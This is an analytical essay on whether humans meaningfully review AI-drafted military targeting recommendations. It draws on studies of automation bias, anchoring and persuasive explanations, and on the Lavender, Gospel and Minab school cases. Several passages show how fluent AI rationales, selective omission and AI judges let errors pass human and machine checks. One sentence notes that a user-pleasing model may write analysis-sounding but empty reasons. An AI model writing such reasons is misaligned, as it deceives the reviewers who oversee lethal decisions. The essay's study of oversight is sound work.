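Telling friend from enemy is an early step in targeting, and it has a right answer. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a task closer to the approver's job. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants saw intelligence on a proposed strike, from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve the strike.

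The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the study had results, asks whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limitations and the gaps in accountability.

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than when it came from an AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, and that there was no evidence of automation bias. The gap disappeared in the experiment that added more detailed information. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations and does not say how large the gap was.

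According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, trust also varied with individual predispositions. A reader's comment on the post gives some examples from the article. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. If that summary is right, approvals depend partly on factors unrelated to the draft or the machine.

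This experiment is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI, but it is weaker evidence that they scrutinise its advice enough. It compared two sources of advice, and people can trust an AI less than a human officer while still approving nearly everything from both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers approved 90 per cent of the strikes proposed by human officers and 80 per cent of those proposed by the AI. The researchers would find a clear aversion to the algorithm, but if a third of the AI's proposed strikes were unsound, soldiers would still have approved at least 13 unsound strikes for every 100 it proposed.

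Preferring the human source may not be a mistake. Aversion, as defined here, means rejecting advice more than its accuracy warrants, and an officer who thinks experienced intelligence staff are better than new software at judging a crowded street could be correct. Calling the preference a bias requires knowing how accurate each source was. Willingness to approve also does not show whether people refused the right strikes.

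### How the results can all be true

The experiments tested different people on different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people trust machines too much or too little.

In the aircraft task, the public were close to guessing, while the cadets were fairly good. People who know they are guessing have reason to take advice from either an AI or a person. The Israeli participants belonged to an armed force whose targeting software was already notorious. Many had probably heard it criticised and may already have had an opinion about such systems, which most people asked about silhouettes in 2022 would not have had.

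The stakes also differed. The silhouette test involved no deaths, even imagined ones, whereas the Israeli participants had to consider civilians who would be killed. The gap between the AI and the human officers was widest where expected civilian harm was high. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Refusing a strike is inaction, so it is an easy choice for a participant who feels uneasy about the deaths in a scenario. In an operations room, an officer may have to explain the same refusal to a superior who wants the target destroyed.

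The studies also differ in whether people gave an answer before they saw the advice. In both aircraft studies they did, and the cadets saw their first answer again before they made their final choice. People don't like to abandon an answer they have just given, so this design probably produces less automation bias than showing the advice first. An approver normally sees the draft first, and the Israeli experiments are closer to that. They still found aversion, which suggests that high stakes can outweigh the influence of an answer already on the screen. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied both the stakes and the order.

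People may also ignore the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre has published experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because the participants were confident in what they could perceive directly. A soldier looking at a doorway has that kind of evidence, but the approver of the warehouse strike has mostly the draft and the images in it, and so has less independent evidence to be confident in.

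These experiments also gave people little chance to develop trust. The aircraft adviser was right half the time over ten rounds, and participants got feedback only during practice. The founding studies found automation bias in people who had worked with an aid that was nearly always right. So the military experiments tested people's first impressions of an AI rather than the effects of getting used to an aid, which the older research studied.

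People under pressure probably rely more on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, where less of the aircraft was visible, than in the easier ones. The effect is small, but the harder rounds were only slightly harder.

### What a survey cannot show about a night shift

At the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders want, each member of a 20-person cell would handle 400 in an eight-hour shift. If one draft in a hundred is unsound, each approver would see about four unsound drafts per shift, at unpredictable times. One might come at five in the morning, after sixty sound drafts in a row. These conditions are very different from those of a cadet who does ten rounds in a classroom exercise for bonus points worth a thousandth of the course mark.

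A survey experiment can reliably show whether a label changes an answer. If researchers randomly tell half the participants that advice comes from an AI and the other half that it comes from an officer, the label caused any difference between the groups. But the participants are fresh, have no queue of cases waiting, and know they are being studied, so the experiment cannot show how closely they would read the three-hundredth draft.

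There is some reason to expect military officers to read an AI's draft less closely. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results or using their own judgment. Business users differ from military officers, but both get tired and can see that checking rarely finds errors.

Experience can also make people averse to machine advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than they do. But people on a targeting staff may not see the mistakes. A damaged building looks much the same from above whether it held missiles or furniture, and the truth may come out months later, if at all, when the approver has moved to another post. Approvers would then keep concluding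 that the system is reliable because they don't see its errors.

Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments could detect only errors of commission, not omission, because participants had no chance to correct anything unless they had first received advice. Omission may well be the greater danger for an approver, because a suspicious reader could find a false statement in the draft, but not a block of flats that the draft never mentions.

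The Patriot accidents also suggest a cause of over-reliance that surveys of individuals leave out. Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel with no bias of their own may follow a system because standing procedures tell them to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. A commander who praises fast approvals and questions every refusal could have the same effect without a written procedure.

The surveys are still good evidence that soldiers do not start out credulous, contrary to what many critics had assumed. If approvers in the field do approve drafts without scrutiny, the more likely causes are their shifts, the queue of drafts and their orders, and choosing different personnel would not help much.

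### Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

A common proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* seems to support this, since explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to its abstract. Whether that is an improvement depends on which recommendations people then accepted.

If an approver refuses 30 per cent of drafts, sound and unsound alike, an explanation that lowers both refusal rates to 10 per cent removes the aversion but makes the approver more dangerous, because more unsound drafts get through. A helpful explanation would lower refusals of sound drafts and raise refusals of unsound ones (the catch rate). The gap that disappeared in the Israeli experiment was the difference in approvals between AI and human sources, which would disappear with either kind of explanation.

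Research outside the military is divided on whether explanations help people judge AI output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) both state a benefit in their titles. But there is also evidence that an explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong output instead of helping them notice the error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective tactics got people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

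Explaining a model's advice doesn't even reliably make people more likely to accept it. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment by Kate Kellogg at Tapestry, a company that owns several lifestyle brands. Kellogg found that people aren't always more likely to trust a model when they can see how it reaches its recommendations, contrary to what earlier research had assumed.

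The results probably differ because "explanation" can mean different things. According to the reader's summary under Schneier's post, the Israeli experiment with explanations showed participants three points of source data for each strike. In the warehouse case, these might be an intercepted call, a satellite image and an informant's report. If each is dated, the approver can see that the newest is three weeks old and ask for another look. A paragraph stating that the building "fits the pattern of a missile store" is also an explanation, but it gives the approver nothing to check.

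Source data lets an approver check only what the software shows. Another commenter on Schneier's blog, who describes having worked with analysts, asks how anyone can tell whether they are seeing all the inputs. Suppose the software leaves out a fourth source, a utility company's records showing that families live in flats thirty metres from the warehouse. An approver who carefully checks the other three sources and finds them genuine will be more confident in the strike, and no more likely to ask about the flats.

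## What changes when the machine writes the reasons too

The utility company's records never reached the approver because software had chosen which sources to show. A bare recommendation, such as "strike" or "missile store, 82% match", involves no such choice. It can still be badly wrong, and so can its confidence score. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. But a recommendation comes without reasons, so an officer who has to defend the strike must look for them and may find none.

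A draft also supplies the reasons. For the warehouse it might read: "Intercepts and imagery indicate an active missile store. Three launch vehicles are present. A small munition at midday would probably kill two civilians, which is not excessive given the threat to shipping." The software has picked this evidence from everything on file and narrowed the possible responses to one or two, which don't include waiting a day. It has also written the sentence on proportionality that will enter the record under the commander's name. Instead of building a case from an "82% match", the commander has to look for flaws in a finished one, often without the material needed to do so.

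Most of the evidence on how people review whole drafts comes from civilians (doctors, students and paid volunteers), and only part of it applies to a targeting staff.

### Omission, and what doctors missed

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' online messages. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 such messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained significant errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

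In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty replies unedited. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance.

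The reply about the child is the example most like the missing block of flats, because it gave generic advice about stomach viruses and left out the possibility that mattered. Only five doctors flagged it, though the doctors had the parent's or patient's message to check the draft against. The approver of a strike may have nothing comparable.

This was a small simulation with no real patients. All the doctors worked from drafts, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made without them. Doctors seem more selective in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. In one trial, covering 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. *A systematic review of early evidence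 on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that doctors kept the pleasantries and edited the substance. These doctors often knew the patient, so they could check the draft against what they knew. Some also found the drafts ineffective, so part of the editing may reflect weak drafts and could decrease as drafts improve.

An omission is hardest to catch when everything in the draft is reasonable. Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* gives an example from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which is described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, whereas a doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Checking the advice on diet would not show a reviewer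 that the draft had left out the question about pregnancy.

### Anchoring on the proposed answer

People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If the draft gives an estimate of two civilian deaths, a sceptical officer may raise it to three or four, but might have estimated ten if they had started from a map of the neighbourhood.

Anchoring can affect opinions as well as numbers. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text supporting one side as they typed. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the side its suggestions supported. In a survey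 afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant suggested positive text said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the side the suggestions favoured. Few noticed the slant, with only 10 per cent of those whose views matched the suggestions finding them unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose views they contradicted.

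In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Warning people about the bias, before or after the writing task, did not reduce the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the AI's position. The effect was weaker when people only read the suggestions as fixed text. An officer who composes the reasons with an AI assistant may therefore be swayed more than one who reads and approves a finished draft, even though the first officer looks more involved.

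These volunteers had no training in the subject and nothing at stake, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong. Still, a proportionality judgment, like an opinion about social media, has no correct answer that would show the officer how far the draft had moved them.

Anchoring affects wording too. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined beginners editing AI-drafted audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. One editor added an action that the draft for the film *Tangled* had missed, but kept the draft's phrase "the woman" for Rapunzel. An approver could correct the number of vehicles beside the warehouse but leave in the word "launch", even though the satellite image shows only three long trucks.

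Sometimes the right response to a draft is "we don't know yet". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that gave 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In the last, the advice appeared unasked, as a draft does, and declining fell from 35 to 1 per cent. When a wrong answer cost money, it fell from 39 to 7 per cent. One experiment also measured confidence. Without money at stake, access to AI raised the average confidence score from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers dropped from 28 to 10 per cent.

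People in this experiment stood to lose only ten cents over a film, while a commander could bomb the wrong building. US doctrine also gives commanders an explicit way to ask for a second look. But commanders have to feel unsure before they use it, and in this experiment a wrong answer on the screen made people feel sure.

### Fluent reasons taken for sound ones

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Night-time vehicle movements are consistent with missile resupply." That is true, but the movements are also consistent with deliveries from a bakery. The sentence sounds like analysis but barely favours one explanation over the other. A model whose training has biased it towards pleasing users may produce such sentences whether or not the evidence is good.

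Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave 1,372 people puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent right. People with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. Average confidence was 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without, though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

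People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answer unaided. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a fairer measure.

Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 20 to 12 per cent on puzzles where the chatbot gave wrong advice. Paying people for right answers and telling them at once whether they were right raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. A targeting staff can't easily copy this, because it rarely gets such prompt feedback. Each puzzle also had a definite solution that anyone could work out from the text, which is rarely true of a decision to strike.

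*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separated the effect of the rationale from that of the answer, which Shaw and Nave did not do. In its experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. The table gives the share who agreed with the AI.

| What came with the AI's answer | Answer right | Answer wrong |
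|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while links helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A full draft is most like the last row, where people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as they did with no support. Perhaps people with a satisfying explanation feel less need to read the sources. Only about a quarter of participants clicked on any link.

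Contradictions in an explanation did more to help people resist wrong answers. One wrong explanation claimed that Brazil has over two thirds of South America's population, then put the figures at 213 million out of 430 million. A target folder written by several analysts over the years often contains such contradictions, and a model that turns the folder into one smooth paragraph can remove them.

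Having a second model check the draft may not solve this. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of other models' answers. On average, they rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when an ordinary explanation was added. Text written to persuade had about the same effect (12.5 points), so a draft can mislead a checking model even if it wasn't written to persuade. A checking model would probably do better if it saw only the evidence and the proposed answer.

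### A file that looks like deliberation

When officers wrote their own reasons, a careful page on the flats and the missiles was some evidence that somebody had thought about them. Now software can write that page, and an approver can sign it after opening the file for twenty seconds.

The nearest experiment comes from a classroom. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot and report what they found. The students worked for 12 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with AI help, which included a drafted report. The median report was 16 words long without AI and 52 words with it. Students had an AI draft available for 160 reports, and they submitted 150 of those drafts unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

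Anyone who saw only the reports would have concluded that the students thought more when they did less of the writing. Officers should take more care than students, because they are approving attacks that kill people rather than submitting coursework. Some students may also have left the draft unedited because they had checked it and agreed with it. An investigator couldn't tell from the file alone whether an officer had read an unedited draft before approving it.

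Counting edits won't show whether an approval was real either. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones. They may have been less critical, or the AI's abstracts may have needed less work.

A polished file can also worsen Elish's moral crumple zone. After a wrongful strike, the record would show the commander weighing the residents' lives in detail and getting it wrong, even though the commander never considered them.

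### Two drafts of the same target file

Suppose the list also includes a walled building beside a naval base. Analysts identified it as a barracks in 2017 and nobody has looked since. A school has moved in, much as investigators suspect of the school that an American missile hit at Minab in Iran. Software writes two drafts from the same folder:

- **Draft A:** "Naval barracks. Identification last confirmed 2017. Expected civilian deaths: none."
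- **Draft B:** "Naval barracks. Expected civilian deaths: none."

An approver with 72 seconds can catch the problem in draft A. They can't tell that the building is a school, but they can see that "none" depends on a nine-year-old identification and ask for a new image before deciding. They could still let it pass if half the list has dates like that and old dates have come to seem normal. Adding "No change of use reported" to the draft might also reassure them, even though it would be true because nobody has checked for a change.

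With draft B, a diligent approver can check that the coordinates match the building, that a barracks is a lawful target and that the weapon suits it. Every check succeeds because the draft is consistent and the error lies outside it. The approver could open the folder and find the date, but has no more reason to do so for draft B than for any other entry on the list. If opening a folder takes ten minutes, doing it for a hundred targets takes almost 17 hours. If the drafts showed the dates and fifteen were old, checking those would take two and a half hours.

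The approval of draft B is nominal, however hard the approver worked, unless they look beyond the draft. Otherwise they would have approved it whether or not the building was still a barracks. An approver who knows that every file should carry a date might notice that it is missing, but the software could have left it out or the folder might never have had one.

### When a draft helps

Draft A also shows what a good draft can do. An officer at the end of a night shift may forget to ask how old an identification is, and software that always shows the date will remind them. The software can also list every school and clinic within a kilometre, which few tired people would do from memory.

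Some evidence supports this. Students in Park and colleagues' experiment tried an average of 3.3 kinds of test with AI help and 2.5 without, and some said the AI had caught safety problems they would have missed. As a group, though, the students covered every kind of test even without AI. Six also said they drifted towards the style of the AI's suggestions. A lone officer may therefore gain more from a draft than a staff whose members would each have thought of something different.

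Shaw and Nave's results also favour using the machine if its advice is usually right. In their first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so a chatbot that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would raise average accuracy. For a strike, the average matters less than which mistakes the human reviewer fails to catch.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that military AI could ideally take over technical detail and leave people more time for higher-level choices such as compliance with IHL. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. This reasoning supports letting software calculate distances and blast effects much more strongly than it supports letting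 software write that two deaths are "not excessive", since the time saved was meant for people to consider that question. A draft that lists the considerations but leaves the weighing for a person to write would keep most of the benefit.

### The judge and the clerk

In many courts, law clerks draft opinions that judges then sign, and few people think this means the judges didn't use their own judgment. Commanders have long signed papers their staffs wrote. So judgment can't require writing one's own reasons, and it isn't obvious why a draft from software should be different.

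But the judge usually knows the case from other sources. Lawyers for both sides have filed arguments, and the judge may have told the clerk what the decision would be before the clerk began writing. If the clerk leaves out the defendant's best point, the judge has probably already read it in the defence's papers. The defendant can read the opinion and may be able to appeal.

If a judge read no filings, heard nobody, and signed forty of a clerk's drafts in an afternoon, it would be fair to say that the clerk decided those cases, even if all forty opinions were excellent. The approver of a strike can easily end up in the same position. Nobody appears on behalf of the families in the flats, who will never see the reasons and cannot appeal before the missile lands. A military lawyer may raise their interests, but may have read the same draft first. The approver can question the software, as a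 judge can question a clerk, but a language model can produce a new, equally fluent reason on request, and that reason may have little to do with how the model arrived at the proposal.

Approving someone else's reasons can therefore count as judging if the approver tests them against something that did not come from the draft, such as the folder itself, a view formed before reading the proposal, or knowledge of the town. One way to check is to ask the approver what would have changed their mind and where they looked for it. For the barracks, an approver who can answer "a recent picture of something else, so I asked for one" has made a decision, even if software wrote every word of the file.

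## Where judgment sits in a targeting process: Gaza and Iran

On a real targeting staff, the person who asks for a recent picture of the barracks is more likely to be an analyst than the commander. The Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof based an argument on this division of labour in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Since 2013, critics of autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control", meaning that people should have more than formal control over each use of force. They tend to picture one operator with one weapon and ask what the operator knows at the moment of firing. Ekelhof objects that planners, analysts, weaponeers, lawyers and commanders each make some of the decisions behind a strike, often days before anyone fires.

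Even without AI, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target. Other people chose it, estimated the civilian deaths and checked the coordinates, and the pilot trusts them. If human control required the person releasing the weapon to understand the target, many conventional strikes would fail the test, although nobody calls them autonomous. To tell whether people controlled a strike, we therefore have to look at the whole process.

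The argument seems right as a description, and it affects which reforms could work. Giving the commander ten more minutes won't help much if an analyst accepted the label "missile store, in use" earlier and the draft no longer shows why. The argument is less convincing as reassurance, because an armed force can name twenty people who handled a target without showing that any of them judged it.

### When each stage relies on the one before

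Suppose an analyst accepts the old label on the barracks because a validation board will check it later. The board then approves the target because the analyst has already confirmed the label. The lawyer advises on the facts in the folder, and the commander sees that everyone else has signed. Each has acted fairly reasonably, but nobody has asked whether the building is still a barracks. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The barracks example has the further problem that nobody has judged the strike as a whole.

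The number of checks matters less than whether they draw on different evidence. Suppose four reviewers each catch half of all outdated entries. If they work from separate sources and their errors are independent, one outdated entry in sixteen gets past all four. If all four look up a building in the same database, they read the same label, and half of the outdated entries get through however many reviewers the force adds.

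NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people, went wrong in much this way. In the official account he gave Congress that July, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but used a flawed method to find its address. Reviewers then checked the building against military and intelligence databases, but none of the databases had the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there three years earlier. One intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

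Software can make such shared errors more likely, because a mistake in Maven's single record reaches the analyst, the board and the commander. Offices that kept separate spreadsheets might disagree about a building, and someone might then call to check.

Ekelhof could fairly answer that a process with one shared source of error is badly designed and should be improved. But that would mean that involving people at every stage is not enough. At some stage, someone has to look at the target afresh, with the authority to stop the strike.

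### Gaza

Most of what the public knows about AI in Israel's war in Gaza comes from soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The main exception is Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military has itself described it as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said on the record in 2023 that the system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army used to find about 50 a year.

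The Israeli army's Lavender software marks people as possible targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and it marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers rely on the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

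The content of the check was at least as bad as its 20-second length, which critics usually quote. Confirming the target's sex could reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but it could not identify a male rescue worker whose phone records resembled a fighter's, even if the reviewer spent several minutes on it. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the marked people were not militants, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

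The same officers said that other software tracked marked men and sent an alert when they entered their family homes. A program also estimated how many people were inside by taking the number of pre-war residents and subtracting a share for those thought to have fled the neighbourhood. If their account is accurate, software gave the officer approving such a strike the target, the location and the expected deaths, which makes this the most serious case of the objection to spread-out judgment.

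The Israeli military denied much of it. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a talk that the Guardian reported the same month. In 2023 a colonel introduced only as Yoav, who led AI work in the army's signals intelligence unit, told a conference in Tel Aviv about software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, after which staff choose a threshold. But the talk concerned earlier operations and is not evidence of how carefully officers checked names in late 2023. Several anonymous witnesses give matching accounts of those checks, which the military officially denies.

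The software only ranks people, so a commander has to decide how high a score makes someone a target. Lowering that cut-off adds people about whom the evidence is weaker, so the error rate measured at one cut-off is a poor guide to the error rate at another. According to +972's sources, the cut-off changed during the war.

Commanders also set a limit on civilian deaths. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a December 2024 New York Times article by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues, describes an order that the military leadership issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even one on a low-ranking fighter. The article draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. The military acknowledged that it had changed its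 rules after the attack and said that its forces had followed the law.

Ekelhof's argument fits this evidence. Even with a perfectly accurate list and an hour to review each name, an officer could still have approved a strike expected to kill fifteen neighbours, because someone senior had already decided that fifteen deaths were acceptable. An inquiry that looked only at the 20 seconds the officer spent on each name would miss the person who made the most important choice.

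But the objection also applies. The army's leaders set the limit without considering any particular family, and officers then made decisions about particular families under a limit they had not chosen. The law requires someone to judge whether each attack is proportionate. If officers treated the limit as settling that question, neither they nor the leaders made the judgment the law requires.

### The pace and the software in Iran

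The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, alongside Israel's. Press reports put the number of targets in the first 24 hours at over 1,000. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. The official White House count, which Klare cites, is more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Together, these counts imply an average of about 460 targets a day over the first twelve days and 290 a day afterwards.

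The opening day was therefore by far the busiest, but the staff also had the most time to prepare for it. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. The United States and Israel had set the deadline for the first morning's list themselves, so they could not blame the enemy for any hurry in approving it, as a commander approving targets in the third week might.

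The role of AI in preparing that list is much less certain. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor interviewed former officials and people familiar with the campaign for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which takes a sceptical view of AI's role. The Post's reporters give a rather different impression.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools sift data, and people make every final decision to fire | Admiral Cooper | Official |
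| Maven suggested targets, gave coordinates and ranked them before the war | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Anonymous |
| Maven with Claude turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Anonymous, two people |
| Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven | Albergotti | Anonymous |
| AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file | Albergotti | Anonymous |

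The second and last claims are in tension. Maven helped to shape the opening list if it supplied coordinates and a ranking for buildings that had been on file for years, but it had little to do with a building on an old naval base if staff used it mainly to find moving missile launchers. Both claims could be true of different offices. A former senior defence official, whom the Post didn't name, warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved in the worst strike of the first day, since the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades.

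### The school at Minab

That strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor said it happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission has since reported that an American air strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people at the school, 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. In a letter dated 13 July, senators wrote that if the reports were true, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

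In the latest official finding, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. That standard is well short of the proof required in a criminal trial. The Pentagon has published no findings of its own. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an inquiry led by a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East (Arab News, *A US general is leading probe into Iran school strike*, 2026). Members of Congress say that Central Command received a version of the report in April. It was still unpublished on 23 October. President Trump has conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake may be to blame, but says he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

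The building's history is much clearer. The school stood on what had been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined show that a fence went up between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the Pentagon's database of possible targets, still listed the school as a legitimate military target, a label dating from when it was part of the base, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. In March, two people briefed on the inquiry's first findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated information to create the strike's coordinates (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school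 in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

Anonymous sources disagree about what the military thought it was hitting. One told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether the missiles had gone astray or officials had confused the two buildings. CNN's sources said the military believed the site was a naval base. Confusing neighbouring buildings is a different mistake from failing to update a label, and most of the later reporting supports the second explanation.

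### Old data or too little time

Many people at first blamed AI for the Minab strike. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. On this view, analysts missed visible changes to the site, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) also blames the institution. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Kevin Baker, in a Guardian essay reposted by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee, blames years of human choices and complains that people were arguing about a chatbot while nobody argued about Maven.

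Albergotti goes further, suggesting that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can compare old and new images or search the web. That is probably true of software used to examine the building, but software used to rank database entries would start from the label "military facility" and could move the school up the list. Whether AI would have prevented the strike depends on which task it was given.

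In the rival account, the fault lies in the conditions under which people reviewed the list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but argues that AI systems amplify such failures and make them routine. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again, given the speed and scale of the operation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, said that checks have to keep up as the tempo rises and the pressure for more targets grows. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. But the first reports of that assessment, in March, mention old data and no such list,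 and officials told the New York Times then that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

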